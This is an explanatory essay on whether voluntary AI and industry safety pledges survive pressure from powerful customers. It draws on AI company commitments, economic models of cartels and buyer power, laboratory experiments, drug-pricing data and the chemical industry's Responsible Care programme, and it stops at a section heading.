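# When voluntary industry safety pledges survive pressure from a powerful customer

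## Voluntary safety pledges and customers who ask for exemptions

A voluntary safety pledge is a public promise by one or more companies to limit their conduct beyond what the law requires. A pledge comes under pressure when an important customer wants something it forbids. Suppose a company sells an AI model under a policy that forbids using it to track people without their consent. Its largest customer, a government agency, wants to do such tracking, believes the law allows it, and asks for an exception. If the company refuses, it may lose the contract to a competitor with no such policy. If it agrees, its other customers, its staff and the public learn that it will make exceptions for a big enough buyer. Economists, lawyers and management scholars have studied parts of this problem for decades, mostly in industries other than AI.

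### Who can enforce a pledge

A "pledge" can be a promise that an industry makes together, a policy that one company sets for itself, or a term in a contract. The three differ in who can act on a breach.

Companies that make a joint pledge often do so through a trade association, which writes rules for its members and may check whether they comply. The association can do little to punish a member except expel it, as the management scholar Michael Lenox explains in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (2003). Antitrust law keeps competitors from jointly boycotting a firm, fines are likely to worry antitrust regulators, and a member that dislikes its punishment can leave.

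A company's own policy binds its customers more firmly than it binds the company. Under its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, may warn customers, slow or suspend their access, or cut them off. If the company breaks its own promises, the main outside enforcers are consumer-protection authorities. The US law firm Kelley Drye argues in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* that the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that makes a public promise and breaks it. The commission has done so against firms that falsely claimed to follow voluntary programmes on transferring European personal data, and US states have nearly identical powers. California used its powers to sue OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable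 Relief* rests partly on OpenAI's assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control, which the state alleges it did not. Because these laws target companies that promise one thing and do another, they are much less effective against a company that openly changes its promise first.

A use restriction is a supplier's rule on what customers may do with its product, and it has the most legal force when it is written into a contract. The procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman points out in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that suppliers routinely restrict government buyers this way. When a US agency buys commercial software on commercial terms, the supplier's usage policy is the starting point for the contract.

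Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and a government customer has powers that most parties lack. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, notes that a US agency can end a contract for its own convenience or order changes to it. Under the ordinary procurement rules, a contractor who objects must usually keep working and seek compensation afterwards. Some military AI agreements fall outside those rules, leaving the supplier with only the remedies it negotiated. Tillipman argues that enforcement in practice depends on the technical controls the supplier keeps once the customer has the model. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can at least block a forbidden use as it happens.

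### The pledges that AI companies have made

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the White House. According to the text in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, they promised to:

- test their systems before release, with help from outside experts;
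- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways of marking AI-generated content;
- report publicly what their systems can and cannot do, and which uses are inappropriate;
- research the risks to society;
- apply AI to large social problems.

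Nine more companies signed over the following year. The White House set up no mechanism to monitor what any of them did, a flaw that Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) criticise in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 organisations went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework that sets thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below them. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains no penalty and names no enforcer. The signatories can also change their approach, provided that they explain the change publicly.

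Individual companies also have their own frameworks, some older than the Seoul commitments. Anthropic first issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models, in September 2023. The company calls the policy voluntary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026. Usage policies, by contrast, govern customers. Anthropic's prohibits, among other things, using Claude to design weapons or to track people without their consent.

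Companies have kept these promises unevenly, but they matter because so little else applies to the most advanced systems. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six arrangements for governing AI and rates voluntary commitments by the leading laboratories as the weakest in design, though the ratings are one analyst's judgement. Rost includes the commitments because they are the governance in operation for the most capable AI.

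None of the eight White House commitments limits what a customer may do; the closest is the promise to report which uses are inappropriate. The Seoul commitments cover the risks that a model poses, so a customer's request would conflict with them only if it involved removing safeguards that keep a model below its risk threshold. The limits that a military or police customer is most likely to contest, on weapons and surveillance, are in separate company policies, and no joint pledge commits a company's rivals to the same limits.

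### How a customer's request differs from cheating

Research on broken industry promises deals mostly with cheating, where a firm joins a programme for the good reputation, skips the expensive part, and counts on nobody noticing. Lenox calls such firms laggards and proposes inspecting members and expelling those that fail inspection.

That remedy works poorly when a customer asks for an exemption, meaning permission for that customer alone to do what the pledge or use restriction forbids. The request is open between the two parties, so an inspector has nothing to uncover. The customer also offers money for the breach, whereas a cheating firm only saves money. Buyers can often discipline a bad supplier by leaving, but here the most important buyer will leave if the supplier keeps its promise.

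A supplier can also give way without breaking any rule. It can rewrite its policy and comply with the new version, as the Seoul commitments expressly allow, or it can use an exemption clause that it wrote in advance. Anthropic's clause lets it agree to different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate.

Governments can put more pressure on suppliers than private customers can. Besides withdrawing their business, they can punish a supplier and make the same demand of every supplier at once. In January 2026 the US Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to add an "any lawful use" term to its AI contracts within 180 days. This term lets the customer use a product for anything legal, even if the supplier's own policy forbids it. The Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the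 Department of War) can also issue a supply chain risk designation. This is a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, and it shuts the supplier out of them. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the department did this to Anthropic in 2026, after the company refused to allow autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Tillipman expects other suppliers to respond by accepting whatever terms the government asks for.

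### Four conditions that may decide the result

Enforcement is any means of detecting and penalizing a breach, such as an audit, expulsion, a lawsuit, a fine or a regulator's action. It might matter because a supplier that would be penalized for giving in can weigh the penalty against the customer's money, and can tell the customer about it.

The second condition is the size of the coalition, meaning the group of suppliers that hold to the same limit, whether by agreement or separately. A large coalition might matter because it leaves the customer without a substitute supplier that can provide what the first one refuses.

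Reputational stakes are the standing a supplier would lose with other customers, staff, investors or the public by giving way. They might help a pledge survive because that loss can exceed the value of a single contract. They can also work against a pledge, since some investors and voters will think worse of a company that turns down its own country's armed forces.

Buyer dependence is the share of a supplier's business that the customer controls, directly or through others. It might matter because a company can most easily refuse a customer it can do without. A government that accounts for only a few per cent of a company's sales controls a much larger share if it can make its contractors stop doing business with the company too.

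A company's dependence on a powerful customer threatens its safety pledge less if the whole industry keeps the same pledge, because the customer then has no other supplier to turn to. But if nobody enforces the pledge, each company has a reason to break it before the others do and win the contract.

### Holding, rewording and dropping

A pledge holds if the customer still cannot use the supplier's product in the way it asked to. A supplier rewords its pledge if it keeps a limit but changes the terms to fit the demand, and drops the pledge if it removes the limit.

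Rewording can change a pledge modestly or reduce it to a restatement of the law. As a modest example, Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes contractual exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as analysis to combat human trafficking. The company's bans on weapons design, domestic surveillance, censorship and disinformation still applied to those agencies, according to its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*. At the other extreme, a supplier rewrites a sentence about surveillance or weapons so that it forbids only what the law already forbids. The sentence then no longer meets the definition of a pledge, but it may still have some value because, as Tillipman observes, a supplier can treat a violation of a legal duty restated in its contract as a breach of the contract.

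Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped the promise in its safety framework to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. The pressure came from competitors, not from a customer. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". In the same week, Anthropic kept the two use restrictions that lost it the Pentagon's business. A company's general reputation for being principled is therefore a poor guide to which of its promises will last.

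A supplier can keep its pledge while the customer gets what it wants from another supplier. Hours after Hegseth announced the designation of Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on "any lawful use" terms. The agreement includes limits, but lawyers dispute how strong they are. A kept pledge therefore doesn't show that the use it ruled out was prevented.

A pledge can survive pressure and still be a bad rule. Some exemptions are justified, because a company that writes a general ban cannot foresee every legitimate purpose, and an agency with clear legal authority, proper safeguards and independent oversight may have one. Some industry rules also serve the firms that wrote them, and Lenox notes antitrust experts' worry that leading companies use self-regulation to force out cheaper rivals. When the customer is a government, there is also the question of who should set the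 rules. Tillipman and Rosen both argue in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that private contracts are the wrong place to settle rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In their view, a company's refusal, even if well meant, is at best a temporary substitute for rules that legislatures have not made.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Economic models can show which incentives would lead a supplier to refuse or give way, if their assumptions hold. Laboratory markets test whether people with real money at stake behave as the models predict. Statistical studies of self-regulation programmes, in which industry bodies write rules for their own members, measure whether members behave better than outsiders. Because of self-selection, firms that join differ from firms that stay out, so a simple comparison is misleading. Lenox found, for example,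 that the dirtier firms tended to join the US chemical industry's main programme.

Studies of inspectors and auditors come closest to isolating the effect of depending on a customer, because the firm under inspection often pays the inspector, but that customer wants a lenient verdict rather than a forbidden product. Researchers can use share prices and sales to measure damage to a company's reputation. Case histories include powerful customers, but there are few of them, and writers tend to pick the dramatic ones. Audits of AI companies show which promises the companies kept in ordinary times. The Pentagon dispute shows what happened under direct pressure, but it is a single case. Antitrust law affects whether competitors may agree to form a coalition at all.

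Most studies of self-regulation don't involve a powerful customer. In Lenox's account of the chemical industry, regulators, activists and consumers all press firms for more restraint, and no large buyer asks for less. Such findings don't apply directly to an AI company facing a defence ministry. The first question is how unenforced pledges fare when nobody is asking for a breach, since a pledge that fails then is unlikely to do better under pressure from a rich customer. The second is how far people who depend on a customer's money bend their judgement in its favour. Once those are answered, one can ask whether the same forces operate, and how strongly, when the customer is a state that can punish the supplier and only a handful of companies can build the product.

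## Economic models of suppliers facing a large buyer

A supplier asked for an exemption can compare what the customer offers with what agreeing would cost it elsewhere. Suppose the order would bring $100 million in profit, but dropping the use restriction would cost the supplier $150 million because other customers would leave and some of its best staff would resign. Agreeing would leave the supplier $50 million worse off, so it refuses.

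The answer changes if the customer can punish a refusal. Suppose it can cancel other contracts and tell its own contractors to stop buying from the supplier, which would cost the supplier $100 million. Agreeing still leaves the supplier $50 million worse off than if the customer had never asked, but refusing now leaves it $100 million worse off, so it agrees. Any threatened loss above $50 million would have been enough. In general, a supplier concedes when the profit on the order plus the damage the customer can do exceeds the loss that agreeing would cause elsewhere.

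The loss elsewhere is the supplier's reputational stake, and its dependence on the buyer determines both the value of the order and the damage from the threat. Enforcement adds to the cost of agreeing. In the example with the threat, a fine or lawsuit costing the supplier more than $50 million would make refusal cheaper again. Rewording can lower the cost of agreeing. If the supplier finds language that satisfies the customer and that most outsiders still read as a limit, its loss elsewhere might fall to $60 million, and it would agree to the new wording without any threat.

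The comparison simplifies the real decision. A company knows the value of a contract fairly well but has to guess at the damage to its reputation, which may bias it towards the contract. Some companies may also consider certain uses wrong and refuse them at any price.

Economists call the ability of large buyers to win price concessions from suppliers "countervailing power", a term J. K. Galbraith coined in 1952. Snyder's survey *Countervailing Power* (2008) lists several reasons why size might help. A large buyer can more credibly threaten to make the product itself, a supplier that loses a large order may struggle to sell as much to anyone else, and competing suppliers may fight harder for a big order than for a small one. Size can also work against the buyer. Inderst and Montez (2019) model bargaining between several buyers and several sellers and find that a larger buyer pays a higher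 unit price when buyers have little bargaining power. In their model, size makes the two sides depend on each other, so a customer that needs a great deal of a product also has more to lose if bargaining breaks down.

### A pledge that several suppliers share

Now suppose five suppliers hold to the same pledge. They gain 50 a year from it, or 10 each, perhaps because the public trusts the industry or because legislators leave it alone. Money next year counts for 0.9 of money this year, a ratio that economists call the discount factor. Each supplier's share is then worth 10 this year, 9 next year, 8.1 the year after and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. If a customer offers one of the five an order in return for an exemption, the supplier refuses if the order is worth 40, because it would give up 100 to get it, but accepts if the order is worth 200.

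If ten suppliers share a yearly benefit of 50, each gets 5 a year and, with a discount factor of 0.9, has a stake of 50. An order worth 60 would tempt each of them, although they would refuse it if only five suppliers shared the benefit. In general, each supplier's stake is B/(n(1 − d)), where B is the yearly benefit, n is the number of suppliers and d is the discount factor. A supplier refuses any order worth less than its stake.

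These results rest on the strong assumptions that one exemption permanently ends the pledge for everyone and that the other suppliers find out about it at once. They also depend on the total benefit staying at 50 however many suppliers share it, and on the customer placing only one order and being unable to punish anyone.

The first assumption matters most. If the other four suppliers keep their pledge after the fifth breaks it, the yearly benefit falls only from 50 to 40, and all five still share it because legislators continue to leave the whole industry alone. The supplier that broke the pledge loses just 2 a year, worth 20 in all, so it would take the order of 40 that it refused before. Patience matters as well. If next year's money counts for only 0.8 of this year's, each supplier's stake falls from 100 to 50. A company that is short of cash or expects a rival to overtake it soon may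 well discount the future that heavily.

A supplier must also guess what the others will do. If it expects a rival to accept an order it refuses, refusing will not save the pledge. When the pledge's survival is worth 100 to a supplier and the order is worth 40, the supplier should refuse only if it thinks the chance of a rival accepting is below 60 per cent. A pledge that every member wants to keep can therefore fail because the members doubt one another.

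### Price cartels and large orders

The published models behind this example mostly concern price cartels, in which a few sellers keep prices high without a contract that a court would enforce. As in the example, each seller gains from the group's restraint but would gain more, for a while, by abandoning its own.

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, worked out when a group of firms can keep prices high. In their model, firms set prices repeatedly, and each sees the current level of demand before choosing its price. If all N firms keep to the high price, each earns one Nth of the total profit. A firm that cuts its price slightly takes the whole market, so it gains N − 1 times its usual share. From then on all the firms sell at cost, and the price-cutter loses its share of every future year's profit. That future loss is the same whatever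 demand is today, but the gain from cheating grows with today's demand. Above a certain level of demand, the gain exceeds the loss, and a firm does better by cutting its price.

The group need not collapse when demand passes that level. In the model, it lowers its price just enough to remove the temptation and keeps what profit it can. A group of suppliers with a shared safety limit might similarly reword its pledge when an unusually large order appears, loosening the limit a little so that no member wants to abandon it. In the 1984 working-paper version, more firms, or less patient ones, can hold the full price in fewer situations. Selling at cost from the start is also always a possible outcome in that version, since a firm that expects no future profit from cooperation has nothing to protect.

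Rotemberg and Saloner cite the railroads of the 1880s, the car industry of the 1950s and cement prices as support for their theory. Later evidence is mixed. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of US manufacturing data, found that industries with high profit margins behaved as the theory predicts. But it found little sign of price wars in the largest price falls in concentrated industries, in either booms or recessions.

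A large buyer, like a boom in demand, can tempt suppliers to undercut one another. Snyder's *Why do larger buyers pay lower prices?* (1998) models a market in which a different buyer arrives each period, and suppliers compete hardest when an unusually big one appears. One numerical example has six suppliers and a discount factor of 0.9. Three quarters of the buyers are small, and the rest are twice as large. The suppliers can charge small buyers the full monopoly price of 0.5. The monopoly price for large buyers would be 1, but the suppliers can charge them at most 0.38 before one has an incentive to undercut the rest. In a second example, with buyers of every size, suppliers charge the full monopoly price up to a cutoff size, above which the price falls as size increases. If safety pledges work the same way, a supplier can turn down ordinary customers for years without learning whether it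 could turn down an exceptionally large one.

A buyer can also make its order unusually large by waiting. Snyder (1996), in *A dynamic theory of countervailing power*, cites an example from the economists Scherer and Ross. In 1955 and 1956 the five US producers of the antibiotic tetracycline submitted identical bids of $19.1884 per bottle to the Veterans Administration, whose largest purchase was 30,000 bottles. In October 1956 the armed forces' medical purchasing agency asked for 94,000 bottles. Two firms bid the usual price, Bristol-Myers bid $18.97, and Lederle bid $11.00, a cut of more than 40 per cent.

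In Snyder's model, a buyer holds repeated auctions and can let its orders pile up between them. A unit it buys one period late is worth a fraction θ of its original value. N sellers can sustain the full monopoly price only if the discount factor is at least (N − 1)/(N − θ). For five sellers and a buyer that cannot wait (θ = 0), the threshold is 0.8. If a unit keeps three quarters of its value after each period's delay, the threshold rises to about 0.94. Five sellers with a discount factor of 0.9 could therefore charge the first buyer the full monopoly price but would have to charge the second less. The second buyer need not wait to get the lower price, because the sellers lower their regular price to remove its reason for waiting.

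The same logic applies to the earlier pledge example. A customer that placed five separate orders worth 40 each would not get an exemption, because each order is worth less than the stake of 100. It would get one by bundling them into a single order worth 200.

Snyder then adds other buyers, which helps the sellers because one that undercuts the group loses its future profit from every buyer. In the example with five sellers, when the large buyer makes up half the market, the threshold falls from 0.94 to about 0.89, so sellers with a discount factor of 0.9 can hold the full price again. This is one formal version of the claim that a supplier's ability to refuse a buyer depends on how much it relies on that buyer. *Using List Prices to Collude or to Compete?* (Cussen and Montero, 2024) reaches a related result for wholesale markets where suppliers negotiate private discounts. Public list prices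 allow suppliers who already collude against small buyers to extend the collusion to large ones. A published usage policy that covers every customer may have some of the same effect, because exempting one buyer puts the supplier's dealings with all the others at risk.

How a buyer becomes large also matters in Snyder's model. When existing buyers combine their purchasing, all buyers pay less and the sellers lose. When a buyer grows by bringing new demand to the market, it pays less, the other buyers pay more, and the sellers gain overall. The Pentagon's order to put an "any lawful use" term in all its AI contracts is closer to the first case, since it turns many separate purchases into a single demand.

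### Agreements that nobody enforces

In the cartel models, every firm helps punish a cheat because selling at cost is its best choice once the others do so. Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) examines what happens when the remaining members of a treaty punish only as far as it suits them. Treaties resemble voluntary pledges in that no outside body can force anyone to join or comply.

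Barrett calls an agreement stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) has published a worked example of how many of ten identical countries with a shared pollution problem would sign an agreement. Each country benefits from every country's clean-up and pays for its own. Each would earn 3,800 with no agreement and 20,000 if all ten cooperated fully.

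If two countries sign, each earns 4,000, while each of the eight outsiders earns 4,600 because it enjoys the cleaner environment and does little itself. A third country also earns 4,600 if it joins, so it loses nothing. With three members, each outsider earns 6,200. A fourth country would earn only 5,600 by joining, so it stays out. The agreement stops at three countries and raises the total gain from 38,000 to 57,200, out of a possible 200,000.

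A mild form of punishment holds the three together. When a member leaves, the others find it worthwhile to clean up a little less, which hurts the leaver. This fails in a large group, because one departure barely affects the remaining members and gives them little reason to change their conduct. The number three is specific to this example, and under other assumptions about costs and benefits the stable group ranges from no countries to all of them. Barrett finds more generally that when many countries share a resource, a self-enforcing agreement attracts many members only if it improves little on what they would have done anyway. A safety pledge may likewise attract many signatories because it requires little of them.

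Barrett also distinguishes between joining an agreement and complying with it. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett 2000) finds that countries comply with treaties very well, partly because a country that breaks its word will find it harder to make agreements later. Deterring free riders, who gain from an agreement while contributing too little, is much harder. Sanctions can help: if members refuse to trade with non-members, each country prefers to join once enough others have, and members then rarely have to carry out the threat. A pledge could work the same way if large private customers bought only from suppliers that had signed it. Barrett faults the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change for concentrating on targets and timetables at the expense of participation and enforcement. The Seoul commitments on AI have the same weakness, since they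 include risk thresholds but no penalty.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) gives a different reason for firms to keep a promise, which is fear of the law that would replace it. In its model, consumers can press the government for regulation, but organising is costly. Firms move first and restrain themselves just enough that consumers decide a campaign is not worth the trouble. The restraint lasts as long as the threat of regulation does. A supplier has less reason to fear that conceding will bring regulation when the customer asking for an exemption is the government, because the body that could pass the law then wants the limit removed, at least for its own purposes.

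### Why coalition size pulls in two directions

A coalition has to be large enough to leave the customer without a substitute and small enough that each member still has a strong reason to keep the pledge. These requirements can conflict. In the earlier example, the pledge is worth 50 a year in total and the discount factor is 0.9. If five of the ten companies that can make the product sign, each has a stake of 100 and refuses an order worth 60, but the customer buys from one of the other five. If all ten sign, the customer has no other supplier, but each member's stake is only 50 and any of them would accept the order, so neither coalition prevents the use.

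The conflict disappears if few companies can make the product. With these numbers, a coalition of every capable supplier can refuse an order of 60 if it has at most eight members. Frontier AI may be such an industry, though the number of capable suppliers depends on the customer's purpose, since an older or openly available model is an adequate substitute for some uses.

A modest penalty could also help. The ten suppliers would each gain 10 by taking the order of 60, so a fine of more than 10 for breaking the pledge would be enough to deter them. Stronger enforcement can therefore partly make up for a smaller coalition, and the reverse. A penalty far too small to deter a lone supplier facing a huge order may keep a broad coalition together.

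The conflict also depends on the assumption that the benefit is a fixed sum. If every new signatory makes the pledge more credible, the total may grow with the coalition. If it grew by 10 a year with each member, every supplier's stake would stay at 100 whether five or ten had signed. Whether the benefit of real pledges is closer to fixed or growing is an empirical question that the models cannot settle.

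### Laboratory markets

Experimenters have tested parts of this theory by paying people to act as buyers and sellers. In *Buyer Concentration as a Source of Countervailing Power* (Engle-Warnick and Ruffle, 2006), one seller faced either two or four buyers for 30 rounds. In each round the seller posted a price and buyers decided how much to buy. Buyers could not bargain, make counter-offers or coordinate, so they could put pressure on the seller only by turning down profitable purchases. The experimenters set the costs and values so that the competitive price was about 0 on their scale and the monopoly price was 20.

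The median price was 12 in markets with four buyers and −7, slightly below the competitive range, in markets with two. Yet individual buyers turned down about the same number of units per round, 0.79 with two buyers and 0.77 with four. To find out why the prices differed, Engle-Warnick and Ruffle ran the markets again without telling the sellers how many buyers they faced. The price gap disappeared for the first 14 rounds. They conclude that sellers who know they have only two customers price cautiously from the start, for fear of losing half their sales. In later rounds of the second experiment, however, two-buyer prices fell well below four-buyer prices. Caution based on knowing the number of buyers cannot explain that later drop.

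If AI suppliers behave like these sellers, a dependent supplier may give in before its customer makes any threat. Outsiders would then see very few open confrontations and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the pledge was under no pressure.

Competition between sellers adds to the pressure. Engle-Warnick and Ruffle describe an experiment, published by Ruffle in 2000, with two sellers in each market. In one comparison, buyers in two-buyer markets withheld seven times as many units as buyers in four-buyer markets, and prices were significantly lower. A likely reason is that when one of two buyers withdraws, both sellers must compete for the other. But each buyer in the two-buyer markets also wanted twice as many units, which made withholding cheaper, so the result cannot be attributed to the number of buyers alone.

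A buyer's size alone has a limited effect on the price it gets. *Do buyer-size discounts depend on the curvature of the surplus function?* (Normann, Ruffle and Snyder, 2007) reports an experiment in which one seller faced two small buyers, who each wanted one unit, and a large buyer who wanted two. The 72 participants played 60 rounds under three cost patterns. When each additional unit cost the seller more to make than the last, the large buyer's bids were 12 per cent lower per unit than the small buyers', and 14 per cent lower among the bids that sellers accepted. When unit costs were constant or falling, the large buyer got no discount.

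The price a buyer can offer depends on what the seller saves by turning it away. When a seller's costs rise with output, its four units might cost 0, 5, 15 and 60. A small buyer who comes last asks for the unit that costs 60. A large buyer who comes last asks for the units that cost 15 and 60, an average of 37.5, and can therefore offer less per unit. If every unit costs the same, the large buyer has no such advantage. A supplier with no rivals therefore has no automatic reason to favour a customer because it is big.

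Ruffle (2009), in *When Do Large Buyers Pay Less?*, tested the theory of Rotemberg and Saloner and of Snyder more directly, by varying the number of sellers and the sizes of the buyers. The results closely matched the predictions. Small changes in either could create or remove a discount for large buyers, so the discount depended on a buyer's size relative to other buyers. Ruffle also found that small buyers sometimes paid a premium, which the theory had not predicted.

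All these experiments measure prices, and none gave the sellers a promise to keep. They are good evidence about when a large buyer has leverage, but weaker evidence about how that leverage affects a company's public commitments.

### Drug prices and the value of a substitute

The best evidence from a real market comes from a study of antibiotics. *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals* (Ellison and Snyder, 2010) used US wholesale prices for 132 antibiotics from 1992 to 1996 to examine whether large buyers always get discounts or only when they can turn to another supplier.

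Drugstores suit the question well because their ability to switch suppliers depends on the drug. A pharmacist must fill a prescription for a patented drug with that drug, so the store in effect faces a monopolist. When several companies make generic versions, the store can choose among them. Chains and independent stores face the same restrictions and differ mainly in size. Hospitals have more freedom than either because they keep lists of approved drugs, called formularies, and can require their doctors to prescribe a rival product.

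| Type of antibiotic | Chain drugstores, compared with independents | Hospitals, compared with drugstores |
|---|---|---|
| On patent | No measurable difference | 8% less |
| Off patent, original brand | 0.3% less | 33% less |
| Off patent, only one generic maker | 1.7% less | 15% less |
| Off patent, several generic makers | No measurable difference | 15% less |

Drugstore chains got no discount for their size from monopolists and very little from other suppliers. Hospitals, which can credibly refuse to buy a particular drug, got large discounts on every type. Ellison and Snyder suggest that chains got no discount on generics made by several companies because competition may already have pushed the price close to cost for every buyer, leaving large buyers no room to bargain it lower.

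The hospital figures need more caution than the drugstore ones because Ellison and Snyder had no data on secret rebates, which were rare for drugstores and more likely for hospitals, and did not know how large the hospitals were compared with the stores. However, they cite similar findings from other markets. A British inquiry into groceries found that large retailers got discounts on store-brand goods, where a retailer can change supplier, but not on branded goods. Sorensen's 2003 study of US hospital services found that insurers gained more from being able to send patients to cheaper hospitals than from being large.

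For pledges, these findings suggest that a customer's size matters less than whether other suppliers could fill the order. A company whose product has no equal is in the position of the patent holder. A company with three close rivals, none of which has adopted the same limit, is more like the maker of an off-patent brand negotiating with a hospital. If many suppliers offer the product without restrictions, even a small customer can buy it elsewhere, so one supplier's refusal makes no practical difference.

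### How a safety pledge differs from a price cartel

Pledges differ from cartels in several ways, some of which make pledges easier to sustain. A cartel member that cuts its price gains customers across the whole market, whereas a supplier that grants one customer an exemption gains that customer's order but may alarm others into leaving. Concern for reputation can therefore deter a supplier from breaking a pledge, though it tempts a cartel member to cheat. The deterrent works only while the other customers care about the limit, because those who want exemptions of their own will take the first one as encouragement.

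A cartel, however, can punish cheating more easily. Its members can cut their own prices at once, which takes away the cheat's profit. Companies that have pledged not to supply a certain use can retaliate against a defector only by supplying it too, which gives the customer what it wanted and spreads the use they pledged to prevent. A company that believes in its limit has good reason not to do this, so its threat to abandon the pledge is not credible. The defector then risks damaging only its own reputation and the industry's.

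Secrecy can also make a pledge harder to sustain. Rotemberg and Saloner assume that each firm learns its rivals' prices after every round, and in Snyder's 1996 model the buyer announces the winning bid. Contract terms with a private customer are usually confidential, and those with a military customer may be classified. A supplier has much less to lose from granting an exemption if no one will find out. Suppliers that suspect one another of secret exemptions may also give way sooner because, as noted earlier, there is little value in keeping a pledge that others have probably already broken.

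In economic models, a large buyer that breaks a cartel usually benefits consumers, and antitrust law exists partly to make agreements among suppliers hard to sustain. But when a large buyer breaks a safety pledge, it may harm people who are party to neither the pledge nor the contract, and whose losses the supplier and the customer leave out of their calculations.

The buyers in these models have few powers. In Snyder's 1996 model, the buyer can only wait or accept the lowest bid, and Snyder notes that a buyer who could make counter-offers would do better. None of the price-competition models includes the punishments a government can impose on a supplier.

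## Statistical studies of industry safety programmes

In an economic model, a supplier that breaks a shared pledge loses its part of the benefit, but a real company may lose nothing if nobody checks. Researchers can study how companies behave in that position in the US chemical industry, which has run a large voluntary safety programme since 1989. Chemical plants must report their toxic emissions to the government every year, so researchers can compare companies that joined the programme with companies that did not.

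### What chemical companies promised after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident also hurt Union Carbide's rivals. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one firm's accident can harm others in its industry. In polls, favourable opinion of the US chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Except for those who lived within a few miles of a plant, people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with the Responsible Care programme, which every member had to adopt.

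*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that members accepted ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, plant safety and the distribution of chemicals. The codes specified procedures but not results. The pollution code, for example, required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. A company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

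Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's stated policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the programme, but by 2000 it had never done so. It offered help to slow members instead. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

Some scholars expected the programme to work anyway, because chief executives of lagging companies would be embarrassed in front of their peers, managers would absorb new values, and members would teach one another cheaper ways to cut pollution. Others expected companies to join for protection, since membership makes a careless company look like a careful one and lets it argue after an accident that it followed accepted practice. King and Lenox call this a smoke screen, which works only while outsiders find it hard to measure what each company does.

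### Members compared with non-members

According to the American Chemistry Council, companies in its Responsible Care programme are four times safer than US manufacturing as a whole and three times safer than the chemical business as a whole. These figures cannot show that the programme made anyone safer, because companies that were already safer may have been more likely to join.

King and Lenox made a more careful comparison, using the Toxics Release Inventory, the government's record of emissions from individual plants, for 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to chemicals that trigger an emergency response at smaller spills. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch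 of the industry would normally emit, and classed each plant as dirty or clean for its type depending on whether it emitted more or less than that.

Large companies, companies that concentrated on chemicals and companies with well-known names were more likely to belong. They had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Companies that were dirtier than others of their type were also more likely to belong, as were companies in the dirtier branches of the industry. Economists call this adverse selection, in which a programme that cannot turn anyone away attracts the firms that most need its cover. Lenox adds that a few larger and cleaner companies joined too.

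After 1990, members cleaned up more slowly, relative to companies of their type, than non-members did. The gap was statistically significant in the main analysis, but not when King and Lenox controlled for all fixed differences between companies, a method that can estimate the programme's effect only from companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme brought no improvement than that it did harm.

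Meanwhile, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. In the company-level analysis, the yearly rate of improvement rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. Responsible Care may have done more for companies outside it than for its members, perhaps because activists and regulators turned their attention to the outsiders. Another possible explanation is that members reported their emissions more fully than others in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were and left them less room to improve.

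### Correcting for who joins

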